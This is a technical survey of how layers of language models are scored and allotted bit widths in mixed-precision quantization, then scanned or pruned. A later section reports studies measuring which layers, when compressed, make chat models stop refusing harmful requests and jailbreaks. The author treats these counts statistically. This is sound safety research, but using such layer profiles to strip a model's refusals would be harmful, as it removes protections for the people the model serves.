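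Zeng, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *LSAQ*, objected that the cosine does not show whether a layer changes the meaning of its input. They take the stream at the last token of a text, before and after the layer, multiply each vector by the model's table of token vectors, and list the $k$ tokens with the highest values. If $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the two sets, the layer's importance is

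$$I_\ell = 1 - \frac{|C_{\text{in}} \cap C_{\text{out}}|}{|C_{\text{in}} \cup C_{\text{out}}|}$$

If the two sets have five tokens each and share three, their union has seven, so the importance is $1 - 3/7 = 0.57$. Like NSDS's weighting of writers, this measure relies on reading intermediate vectors as if they were ready for output.

Using LSAQ's score instead of the cosine ranking made little difference in Llama-2-7B. Both scores ranked the same eight layers, 22 to 29, lowest, in slightly different orders. With three-quarters of the layers at 4 bits and the rest at 8, average accuracy on six tasks was 61.4% with LSAQ and 61.1% with the cosine ranking. The gain was larger in Llama-3-8B, from 67.6% to 69.1%. The choice of layers cannot matter much at these fairly high bit widths, and it is hard to tell how much either score contributed without a random ranking for comparison.

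A third idea is to measure how concentrated a layer's activations are. In *LieQ*, as the method is called, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Information Effectiveness for Post-Training Quantization in Small Language Models*, multiply the vectors entering a layer by its query, key or value matrix and compute the singular values of the result, $Z$. Compactness is then $C(Z) = e^{H}$, with $H$ defined as in NSDS, so a lower value means that the activations occupy fewer directions. They repeat this with a random, untrained matrix to get $\tilde Z$, and take the relative difference:

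$$\Delta r_\ell = \frac{C(\tilde Z) - C(Z)}{C(\tilde Z)}$$

If the random matrix spreads the activations over 40 effective directions and the trained one over 10, $\Delta r$ is 0.75. Xiao and colleagues reason that training has organized a layer with a high $\Delta r$ more strongly, so errors there should do more harm.

This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in NSDS, where a wide spread of singular values makes a layer more sensitive. Both could be right, since one method uses activations relative to a random baseline and the other uses weights, but neither idea follows obviously from how rounding works.

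The full LieQ score also includes the gain in the share of variance held by the top $k$ directions and the rise in perplexity when the layer is removed. This rise is measured directly for each layer, so LieQ is only partly a proxy. Xiao and colleagues scale each of the three components by its largest value across the layers and average them. They then keep the highest-scoring layer at 4 bits and the others at 2.

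Qwen3-4B has a perplexity on encyclopaedia text of 13.6 at full precision, 18.5 with LieQ at an average of 2.05 bits, and 592,000 with GPTQ at 2 bits. The choice of one layer seems unlikely to explain a difference that large. The GPTQ copy at 3 bits also has a perplexity above 100,000, so the baseline may be faulty, and no comparison uses the same rounding method while protecting a different layer.

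### Scores from the loss

The scores so far rest on intuitions about what makes a layer important. A more principled approach starts from the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimizes, which for a language model is usually the logarithm of perplexity. Quantization changes the weights from $w$ to $w + \delta$. A Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

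Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $H$ is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Both common loss-based scores come from this formula, but each keeps a different term.

*LLM-MQ*, a method from 2023, keeps the first-order term. For a matrix $W$ with gradient $G$ and $b$-bit version $Q_b(W)$, Zhang and colleagues give the score as

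$$s_b(W) = \left|\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\big(W_{ij} - Q_b(W)_{ij}\big)\right|$$

and average it over the layer's matrices. It takes one backward pass through the model on a small calibration set, and unlike LIM it gives a separate value for each bit width. *Automatic mixed precision for optimizing gained time with constrained loss mean-squared-error* extends the first-order approach to errors in activations as well as weights.

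Training pushes the gradient towards zero. *Channel-Wise Mixed-Precision Quantization for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that LLM-MQ's score would therefore differ little between layers if the gradient of a fully trained model is close to zero everywhere. This objection is strongest for text similar to the training data. The gradient on a small calibration sample will not be exactly zero, but part of it will be sampling noise.

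The HAWQ family of methods, which Dong and colleagues began in 2019 for neural networks in general, uses the second-order term instead. If the gradient is zero, the rise in loss from rounding one layer is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. Computing that exactly is impractical for a large model, since the Hessian of a layer with 200 million weights has $4\times10^{16}$ entries. But if the rounding errors point in no particular direction, the average curvature is enough:

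$$\Delta L_\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda_\ell\,\|\delta_\ell\|^2, \qquad \bar\lambda_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_\ell)}{N_\ell}$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H_\ell)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. An engineer can estimate it without writing out the matrix, because $v^\top H_\ell v$ equals the trace on average when $v$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2024) brought the Hessian trace to language models in APTQ, which also accounts for the nonlinear effect of attention.

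A two-layer example shows what curvature adds. Both layers have zero gradient.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared rounding error | 4 | 1 |
| Average curvature | 0.1 | 2 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order estimate of the rise in loss | ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 | ½ × 2 × 1 = 1.0 |

Layer A has four times the squared error of layer B, so reconstruction error would rank A as more sensitive. But the loss is nearly flat around A's weights, and rounding B increases the loss five times as much as rounding A. The first-order score is zero for both layers.

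The expansion is accurate only for small changes to the weights. Assuming small changes is reasonable at 8 bits. At 2 bits, each weight has only four possible values and the error can be as large as the weight itself, so the curvature around the original weights may predict the loss poorly.

### From scores to bit widths

The simplest way to use a score is to rank the layers and keep as many as possible at the higher width. With two widths and layers of equal size, Dumitru and colleagues compute the number of layers that fit:

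$$N_{\text{high}} = \left\lfloor \frac{M_{\text{available}} - M_{\text{low}}}{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}\; N_{\text{layers}} \right\rfloor$$

In their example, a 32-layer model needs 17 GB at the lower width and 34 GB at the higher one, and 20 GB is available. The spare 3 GB is 3/17 of the extra memory needed to raise every layer to the higher width. Since $(3/17) \times 32 = 5.6$, the five highest-ranked layers get the higher width. Zhang and colleagues start from an average bit width $\bar b$ between 2 and 4, then give 4 bits to a share $(\bar b-2)/2$ of the layers and 2 bits to the rest. At an average of 3 bits, half the layers get 4 bits. LSAQ applies the same rule to 4 and 8 bits and adjusts it to the graphics card's memory. With 6 GB, Llama-2-7B gets 10 layers at 4 bits and 22 at 8.

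Ranking uses only the order of the scores and discards their size. If a score estimates the damage at each width, as LLM-MQ's does, an optimizer can use the estimates themselves. It chooses a width $b_\ell$ for every layer so as to

$$\text{minimize } \sum_\ell s_\ell(b_\ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell N_\ell\, b_\ell \le B$$

where $N_\ell$ is the number of weights in the layer and $B$ is the total number of bits available. This is an integer program, and standard software can solve it. In the two-layer example, suppose that the budget allows one extra bit per weight in either A or B. An extra bit roughly halves the grid step and so cuts the squared error to a quarter. It would save 0.15 in A or 0.75 in B, so it should go to B.

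Adding up the scores in this way ignores interactions between layers. The full second-order term also contains products of the errors in different layers. Give A and B errors of length 2 and 1, as before, and a cross-curvature of −0.3 between them. The total rise in loss is then

$$0.2 + 1.0 + (-0.3)(2)(1) = 0.6$$

instead of 1.2. Returning A to full precision would leave B's damage of 1.0, so the model would get worse. This is the same kind of cancellation that Chen and colleagues measured in the residual stream.

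Pham, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Wise High-Impact Parameter Ratio Optimization in Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models*, include such dependencies between layers in a quadratic optimization. Their method varies the share of high-impact weights protected in each layer, rather than the width of the whole layer. Earlier methods protect a fixed share in every layer and store those weights at 16 bits. Pham and colleagues store them at a moderate width so that more can be protected in the same space. In a model otherwise at 2 bits, for example, keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits would add an average of 0.14 bits per weight. Storing 7% at 4 bits would add the same amount, ignoring the space needed to record which weights they are.

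Dumitru and colleagues varied the share of protected weights across layers in SpQR, a method that keeps outlier weights at higher precision. They used LIM to choose which layers of Llama-2-7B got the more generous outlier threshold. At an average of 3.85 bits, perplexity was 5.66, compared with 5.69 for a single threshold. At 3.90 bits, the single threshold was very slightly better. Perplexity ranged only from 5.61 to 5.71 across the whole test, so there was little to gain.

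### How the rankings compare

Dumitru and colleagues also tested whether the order in which layers are reduced matters, by moving them one at a time from 4 bits to 2. With the LIM or ZD order, models stayed close to their original performance until a quarter to a half of the layers had been moved. With random orders, they stayed close only until 5 to 10% had been moved. Reversing the LIM order gave much worse results than following it. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about general ability, although the random baseline used only three orders.

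The better score depends on the model. Quantizing 10 layers of Mistral-7B to 2 bits with simple rounding lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69.2% to 60.6% when the layers were chosen using LIM, and to 41.3% when they were chosen using ZD. In a Qwen model of about the same size, quantizing only five layers lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 46.0% with LIM and to 59.7% with ZD.

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They quantized four models to an average of 3 bits, with half the layers at 4 bits and half at 2, using a rounding method that needs no calibration data. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six reasoning and truthfulness tasks.

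| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Full precision) | 67.9 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| Reconstruction error | 53.7 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 64.3 |
| EWQ | 55.7 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| ZD | 55.2 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| KurtBoost | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| NSDS | 58.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 66.2 |

NSDS ranks first in every comparison, beating the best alternative by 0.7 to 1.7 points. It also does best on perplexity. On encyclopaedia text, Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 7.25 with NSDS and 7.74 with KurtBoost, compared with 6.24 at full precision. All the scores perform about equally at higher bit widths, but EWQ and KurtBoost begin to lose accuracy at around 3.2 bits, while NSDS does so only at 2.6.

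Even so, NSDS's lead is small compared with the 4 to 9 points that every model still loses with it. The comparison also omits two obvious baselines, a random choice of layers and a model with every layer at 3 bits. Without the 3-bit baseline, it isn't clear that mixing 2 and 4 bits was worthwhile.

The runner-up is KurtBoost in both Llama models and ZD in both Qwen models. Among the scores that need calibration data, LIM did best of all in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly ahead of NSDS, and worst in Qwen2.5-7B. Dumitru and colleagues also had trouble with Qwen. They suspected their calibration text, a set of books published before 1919, but LIM still came last when Zhang and colleagues used a large mixed collection of text. The model family therefore looks like a better explanation than the calibration text.

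The positions of the sensitive layers also differ between models. By NSDS's scores, Llama-3.1-8B's sensitive layers are at the very start, between the start and the middle, and at the end. Qwen2.5-7B's are at the start and from the middle towards the end.

All these scores are computed on the uncompressed model, but once the model is compressed, each layer receives input from other compressed layers. *You Had One Job* (2025) tests how much this matters by quantizing the first eight layers to 4 bits and recomputing the scores of the others. The hidden states shift abruptly at the next layer, then settle at a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.95. As LIM measures it, this shift is larger than that caused by a layer that adds a perpendicular vector a quarter as long as the stream.

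### Refusal and the choice of loss

Proxy scores are attractive because they take little computation. Weight statistics need no text, LIM needs one pass over some sample documents, and even a Hessian estimate needs no generated replies. But their designers judge them by perplexity and by tests of general ability, mostly multiple-choice questions. None of the evaluations by Dumitru, Zeng, Xiao, Zhang and their colleagues measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Dumitru and colleagues found that performance suffered more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer than on multiple-choice tasks. This is a reason for caution, since refusing also involves generating text.

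Weight-only scores such as kurtosis do not indicate whether a matrix helps a model refuse requests or spell words. Only an experiment, such as a restoration test, can show whether these scores identify the layers that refusal needs.

Activation scores could use harmful requests as calibration data, but this may not be enough to identify safety-critical layers. LIM would measure how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream on these requests, including changes unrelated to refusal. Xiao and colleagues included HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, among their four diagnostic texts. Models of the same family showed very similar layer patterns on all four, so safety-related text did not by itself produce a distinct set of important layers, at least for scores built on perplexity and compactness.

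Loss-based scores are easier to adapt to a specific behavior, because the engineer can choose the loss. If the engineer replaced the loss on ordinary text with the loss on a set of correct refusals, the rounding errors in layers A and B would stay at 4 and 1. If the curvature of the new loss were 3 in A and 0.1 in B, the estimates would be 6.0 and 0.05, and A would now be the layer to protect. These curvatures are invented, but the curvature of one loss does not mathematically constrain that of the other.

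A suitable target might be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply. The objection to first-order scores would then be much weaker, because training pushes the gradient of the average loss towards zero, but not necessarily the gradient of this margin on a particular request. The score would still be an approximation for small errors, and a very small change in the margin can flip a request near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The resulting ranking would therefore need checking against a scan that counts refusals.

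## Compressing one layer at a time

A single-layer scan measures directly what the proxy scores try to predict. Scanning every layer in turn gives the model's sensitivity profile.

### How a scan works

Before starting, the engineer chooses a bit width, a rounding method and a measure $M$, such as perplexity. The steps are then the same for each layer $\ell$:

1. Round the weights, or the cached keys and values, of layer $\ell$.
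2. Compute $M$ on a fixed set of texts or requests.
3. Return layer $\ell$ to full precision before going on to the next layer.

If $M$ is a loss, so that higher values are worse, the sensitivity of layer $\ell$ at $b$ bits is the relative change

$$\Delta_\ell(b) = \frac{M(\theta_{\ell \to b}) - M(\theta)}{M(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_{\ell\to b}$ is the same model with only layer $\ell$ rounded. If perplexity rises from 8.0 to 8.2, the sensitivity is 2.5%. For refusals, the conditional flip rate takes the place of this formula.

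The time a scan takes depends on the measure. Measuring loss only requires running the model over existing text. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) scanned the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B at 3, 4 and 8 bits, 96 rounds in all, in about 43 minutes on one A100 graphics card. A refusal scan is slower because the model has to write replies. With the 63 prompts that Xu and colleagues used, a 32-layer model would write 2,016 replies per bit width.

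Both groups based their profiles on 3-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits would have almost no effect in most layers, and rounding a single layer to 2 bits might make the model's text incoherent.

Wang and colleagues used plain round-to-nearest instead of GPTQ to measure how each layer responds to rounding alone. GPTQ offsets part of the rounding error, so a layer could look robust in a GPTQ scan only because GPTQ repairs it well. Round-to-nearest also takes less compute, since GPTQ first has to collect activation statistics for every layer it compresses.

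A scan that uses plain rounding can protect the wrong layer when the final model is compressed with GPTQ, which engineers often use, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose plain rounding causes a 4% loss for layer A and a 3% loss for layer B, while GPTQ reduces these losses to 1% and 2%. The plain scan would protect A, although B needs it. An engineer who has already chosen a method would do better to scan with that method, if time allows.

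### Perplexity and reasoning

Wang and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B one layer at a time, in groups of 128. They compared perplexity on encyclopaedia text with the loss on reference answers to GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), using 64 samples for each of the three measures.

To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau. For $n$ layers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If two rankings put $C$ of these pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, then

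$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Rankings compared | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and mathematics | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Perplexity and ARC | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics and ARC | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With 32 layers there are 496 pairs, so a tau of −0.08 means that the two rankings agree on about 46% of them, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The eight Llama layers most sensitive for perplexity and the eight most sensitive for mathematics have only layers 20 and 31 in common, the same number that two random sets of eight would share on average. Wang and colleagues call this the perplexity illusion, meaning that an engineer who protects the layers that matter for perplexity will leave the layers that matter for reasoning unprotected.

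The value of 0.38 for Qwen does not fit this description. With 28 layers, chance would rarely produce a tau that high (p is about 0.005). In this model, perplexity predicts ARC better than mathematics does, so the results do not support a single "reasoning profile" separate from perplexity. Wang and colleagues also report that perplexity depends on layers near the two ends of the network and reasoning on layers in the middle. Their figures for Llama support this only partly, because layers 16, 18, 20 and 21 are among the top eight for perplexity.

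The last layer is the most sensitive by all three measures. Rounding it raises Llama's perplexity by 131%, its mathematics loss by 109% and its ARC loss by 209%. No other layer raises perplexity by more than 5.2% or mathematics loss by more than 2.2%. The measures therefore differ only in how they rank the other 31 layers, each of which has a small effect.

Small effects are hard to rank with 64 samples. Rounding a single layer appeared to reduce the mathematics loss for 10 of Llama's 32 layers and the ARC loss for 24, by as much as 8.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as a kind of regularization, but sampling noise seems at least as likely. Noise in either ranking pulls tau towards zero even when the true sensitivities agree. Scanning twice with different mathematics problems would show how much of the disagreement is noise. If the two mathematics rankings had a tau of only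 0.2 with each other, a tau near zero between mathematics and perplexity would be very weak evidence that the true sensitivities differ.

The mathematics measure is also narrower than "reasoning". It records how well the model predicts a correct solution written by someone else, and a model can do this well but still fail to solve the problem itself. So the scan is good evidence that ranking layers by perplexity does not predict their ranking on this measure, but weaker evidence that different layers do the reasoning.

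Wang and colleagues built a compression method, TASA, on these profiles. It scores each layer as 0.7 times its mathematics sensitivity plus 0.3 times its perplexity sensitivity, then chooses the bit widths that minimize the total score. Changing the mathematics weight to 0.5 or 0.9 lowered average accuracy by at most 0.5 points. They say this is because the mathematics and perplexity rankings are correlated, which contradicts their main finding.

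### Calibration text

Unlike plain rounding, the GPTQ-based method that produces the final TASA model needs sample text. Wang and colleagues varied the mix of encyclopaedia text and mathematics problems in this sample while keeping the average width at 3.5 bits. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K and the average over seven tasks, including GSM8K.

| Share of encyclopaedia text | Llama, maths | Llama, average | Qwen, maths | Qwen, average |
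|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6 | 68.3 | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| 25% | 44.9 | 68.5 | 78.9 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 68.9 | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| 75% | 42.2 | 68.6 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| 100% | 33.7 | 66.8 | 71.9 | 72.5 |

Pure encyclopaedia text, the default, is clearly the worst choice for mathematics. Replacing a quarter of it with mathematics problems raises the score by at least 8 points in both models.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that calibrating on mathematics text alone is a mistake, because the calibration set needs variety. GPTQ relies on the matrix $X^\top X$, where $X$ holds the activations that the sample text produces in a layer. Narrow text concentrates this matrix in fewer directions. In layer 22 of Llama, the effective number of directions falls from 5.8 with encyclopaedia text to 3.3 with mathematics text, and GPTQ then gives less weight to errors in the other directions.

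The mechanism is plausible, but the gains from mixing are small. The best mixture beat mathematics text alone by an average of 0.6 points in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen. In similar builds, changing only the random sample of calibration text produced standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points in the averages. Qwen scored highest on mathematics when calibrated on mathematics text alone. An engineer who wants to preserve refusals might reasonably add harmful requests to the calibration set, but these experiments did not measure refusal, so they can't show how many to add.

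### TAQ and TAQO

*You Had One Job* describes two ways to compress a model for one task, and comparing them is a useful test of the single-layer scan. TAQ (task-aware quantization) is a proxy score. The engineer runs the model on examples of the task and computes, for each layer, the entropy $H_\ell$ of the activations, which is higher when they spread over more directions, and their variance. After standardizing both across layers, the default score is

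$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat H_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat S_\ell, \qquad S_\ell = -\mathrm{Var}_\ell$$

so layers with varied directions but stable values get more bits.

TAQO compresses one layer at a time and measures the effect on the task score, whereas TAQ only estimates each layer's importance. TAQO keeps a layer at high precision if compressing it lowers the task score by at least $\gamma$. Because TAQO uses measured damage, the paper presents it as an upper bound on what TAQ could achieve.

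The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Full precision | TAQO | TAQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 43.16 | 0.73 | 42.33 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.86 | 57.91 | 57.03 | 53.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.43 | 12.65 | 12.06 | 11.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.90 | 18.51 | 18.75 | 17.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.23 | 18.51 | 11.82 | 9.23 |

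TAQO is not an upper bound, because it destroys Phi-4-mini's performance while TAQ leaves it almost intact. This may be because the scan tests each layer with all the others uncompressed, whereas the finished model has many compressed layers at once. The experiment may also be faulty, since AWQ nearly destroys the same model's performance.

The result for Qwen3-4B is the paper's main evidence that protecting scanned layers can make a compressed model better than the original. But TAQO's score for Qwen3-4B is identical to its score for Mistral-7B, and a second accuracy measure is also 34.34 for both models. This looks like a copying error. The 34.34 figure is much closer to Mistral's full-precision accuracy than to Qwen3's, so the apparent gain in Qwen3 deserves little weight.

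The comparison with AWQ is probably unequal as well. By default, TAQ keeps the first and last two layers and about 15% of the others at 16 bits, and another 45% at 8 bits. AWQ normally stores every layer at about 4 bits.

### Scanning for lost refusals

Xu and colleagues ran the scan by rounding the cached keys and values of one layer at a time to 3 bits and counting how many refusals turned into answers. Their 63 prompts consist of 19 direct harmful requests, 21 requests for private information and 23 jailbreaks. At full precision, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 48 of the prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 51. Each model refused 18 of the direct harmful requests, so the profiles mostly reflect requests for private information and jailbreaks.

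The table gives the number of lost refusals for every layer, in order.

| Layers | Qwen-2.5-7B (of 48) | Llama-3.1-8B (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 33, 4, 3, 5, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 6, 10, 3, 4, 2, 4 |
| 8–15 | 5, 1, 3, 1, 5, 6, 1, 6 | 4, 7, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 |
| 16–23 | 3, 1, 5, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 5, 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 3 |
| 24–31 | 3, 2, 1, 10 (last layer) | 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 0 |

In Qwen, compressing layer 0 alone causes 33 lost refusals (68.8%), and the last layer has the next largest effect, with 10. In Llama, layer 3 causes the most, with 10 (19.6%), followed by layer 9 with 7 and layer 2 with 6. The median loss per layer is 3 in both models.

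Three lost refusals may be just ordinary instability. When Xu and colleagues rounded Qwen's whole cache to 8 bits, which barely affects its perplexity, the model also answered 3 of the 48 requests. Llama answered 1 of 51. Most of the small differences between layers in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

The scan also used harsher rounding than a real system would. Xu and colleagues used one scale for the layer's whole tensor because this produces a stronger signal than the per-token rounding in their whole-model tests. Rounding only layer 3 of Llama this way loses 10 refusals, while per-token rounding of all 32 layers to 3 bits loses only 3. A layer's flip rate in this scan is therefore useful for ranking it against other layers, but it does not predict how many refusals a deployed model would lose.

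These profiles differ greatly from the perplexity profiles that Wang and colleagues measured. Rounding the weights of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity by only 0.7%. Rounding the last layer's weights more than doubled perplexity in Llama-3-8B, but rounding the last layer's cache in Llama-3.1-8B did not reduce refusals. Wang and colleagues compressed weights in base models, while Xu and colleagues compressed the cache in chat models, so these results don't establish that fluency and refusal depend on different layers. A fair comparison would measure perplexity and refusal in the same scan of the same model.

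### How certain is the ranking?

With about 50 refusals per model, chance has a large influence on each layer's rate. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates when $k$ of $n$ refusals flip:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96 and $z^2$ is 3.84. (Xu and colleagues print a slightly different formula, but intervals they report match this one.) For layer 3 of Llama, $k = 10$ and $n = 51$, so the centre is $11.92/54.84 = 0.217$ and the margin is

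$$\frac{1.96}{54.84}\sqrt{8.04 + 0.96} = 0.107$$

The true flip rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 11.0% to 32.5%.

| Layer | Lost refusals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 0 | 33 of 48 | 68.8% | 54.7–80.1% |
| Qwen, layer 27 | 10 of 48 | 20.8% | 11.7–34.3% |
| Llama, layer 3 | 10 of 51 | 19.6% | 11.0–32.5% |
| Llama, layer 9 | 7 of 51 | 13.7% | 6.8–25.7% |

The intervals for Qwen's top two layers are far apart. Llama's overlap over most of their length, so the scan does not clearly separate layer 3 from layer 9.

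Overlapping intervals are only a rough test here, because both layers were tested on the same requests. A paired test, which uses only the requests that flip with one layer but not the other, is more exact. The evidence that layers 3 and 9 differ would be strongest if all 7 requests lost with layer 9 were also among the 10 lost with layer 3. That would leave three requests that distinguish the layers, all lost only with layer 3. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even this would be weak evidence. For Qwen, the evidence that layers 0 and 27 differ would be weakest if entirely different requests were lost with each. Even then, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 33 to 10 less than once in a thousand times.

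Xu and colleagues recommend at least 50 prompts for a scan, which is enough to find a layer like Qwen's layer 0. A scan would need roughly 600 refusals to tell a true rate of 20% from one of 14% with reasonable reliability, if each layer's results counted as a separate sample.

Picking the highest of many noisy rates adds a bias of its own. Llama's 32 layers lost 95 refusals in total, an average rate of 5.8%. If every layer had exactly that true rate, the worst-looking layer would still typically lose about 7 refusals, or 14%. Layer 9's result is therefore just what one would expect from the unluckiest of 32 identical layers. A layer with 10 or more would turn up in only about 2% of such scans, so layer 3 probably is more sensitive than average. But the scan selected it because its rate was high, and a rate selected in this way tends to be too high. (This calculation treats all requests as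 equally easy to flip, which they aren't.)

The remedy is to choose the layer using one set of requests and measure its flip rate using another. Xu and colleagues repeated the scan for five models on AdvBench's 520 requests.

| Model | Top layer on the 63 prompts | Flip rate there | Top layer on AdvBench | Flip rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 0 | 82.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 3 | 22.3% |
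| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 33.3% | 1 | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | 3 | 3.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 12 | 5.9% |

The critical layer is the same on both sets for four of the five models, and changes only for Yi. Xu and colleagues describe it as stable in every model with a distinguishable peak on both sets, which excludes Yi. On AdvBench, compressing each of Yi's top three layers separately reduces refusals by 5.9%, 5.4% and 4.8%, and these values are too close for the ranking to mean much.

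The loss from rounding Llama's layer 3 falls from 19.6% to 3.1%, or about 15 of 484 refusals. Selection bias explains some of this drop. The prompts probably explain more, because Llama is much steadier on AdvBench's blunt requests. With its whole cache at 3 bits, it lost 1.7% of its refusals there and 5.9% on the 63 prompts. Layer 3 still came first in the second scan. A layer picked at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so, which makes the repeat better evidence for layer 3 than the original result was. "Critical layer" refers only to rank, though. On AdvBench, Llama keeps 97% of its refusals even when its critical layer is badly rounded.

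### Compressing several layers together

Single-layer flip rates do not add up to the damage from compressing the whole model, because the same request can flip in many single-layer tests but only once in a fully compressed model. Llama lost 95 refusals in total across its single-layer tests, although it started with only 51, and Qwen lost 118 after starting with 48.

Cumulative scans test layers in combination. In a first-k scan, the engineer compresses layers 0 to $k-1$, leaves the rest at full precision, and increases $k$ one step at a time. A last-k scan compresses the final $k$ layers instead, starting from the output end. Together, the two scans help locate the damage. If layer 0 were the only layer that mattered in a 28-layer model, the first-k curve would jump at $k=1$ and the last-k curve would stay flat until $k=28$.

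Xu and colleagues found very different first-k curves for three models at 3 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B loses 68.8% of its refusals at $k=1$, and compressing more layers adds little. Mistral-7B loses 81.6% (31 of 38) by $k=4$, although compressing its most sensitive layer alone removes only 34.2% (13 of 38). Yi-1.5-9B loses refusals more gradually, reaching 73.5% by $k=10$ and a maximum of 91.2% at $k=13$.

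A steep rise at some $k$ does not prove that the newly added layer is important by itself. Compressing it may do harm only because the layers compressed before it have already weakened the refusal. For example, a hypothetical model refuses whenever the log-probability of refusing exceeds that of complying. The margin between them is 1.0 for some request, and compressing layers A and B shifts it by fixed amounts that add exactly.

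| Shift from A | Shift from B | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.6 | refuses | refuses | complies (margin −0.2) |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | complies | complies | complies (margin −1.4) |
| −1.2 | +0.5 | complies | refuses | refuses (margin 0.3) |

A single-layer scan misses the danger in the top row, counts one lost refusal twice in the middle row, and shows a loss in the bottom row that does not occur when both layers are compressed. In all three rows, the shifts in the margin add up, but the flips do not.

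In a real model, the shifts need not add up either. Chen and colleagues measured errors cancelling between layers, and Xu and colleagues found something similar between the keys and values of the cache. In eight of Xu's nine main models, rounding only the keys caused 76% to 102% of the damage from rounding both. A figure above 100% means rounding the values as well slightly reduced the number of lost refusals.

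Measuring the margin instead of counting flips would avoid the threshold problem and detect damage too small to change a reply. Detecting interactions between layers would still require compressing them together. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, so testing every pair on 63 prompts would require generating 31,248 replies.

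## Removing layers and weights

Deleting a layer is a harsher test than rounding its weights, because deletion removes the layer's whole contribution to the residual stream. Researchers usually delete layers to make a model smaller, so they look for layers that can be removed without much damage. The results are also evidence about which layers a behaviour depends on, but they do not directly measure how sensitive those layers are to rounding.

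### Choosing layers by similarity

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}\right]$$

The average is taken over the tokens of some sample text. LIM, the score used to allocate bits, is the negative of the same cosine similarity, so both scores rank the layers in the same order. Men and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the model.

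Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a whole block of $n$ layers to delete. They compare the stream before and after each possible block, at the last token of a text, by angular distance:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at a right angle. After the block with the smallest distance is deleted, brief fine-tuning on web text can "heal" the model.

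Both methods mostly select late layers, but not the last one. Men and colleagues removed layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, 22 to 30 of the 32 in Baichuan-2-7B, and 26 to 35 of the 40 in both Llama-2-13B and Baichuan-2-13B. Gromov and colleagues also found the smallest distances among deep layers, and some of the largest in blocks that included the last layer. The Qwen models were an exception, because some of their early blocks also changed the residual stream very little.

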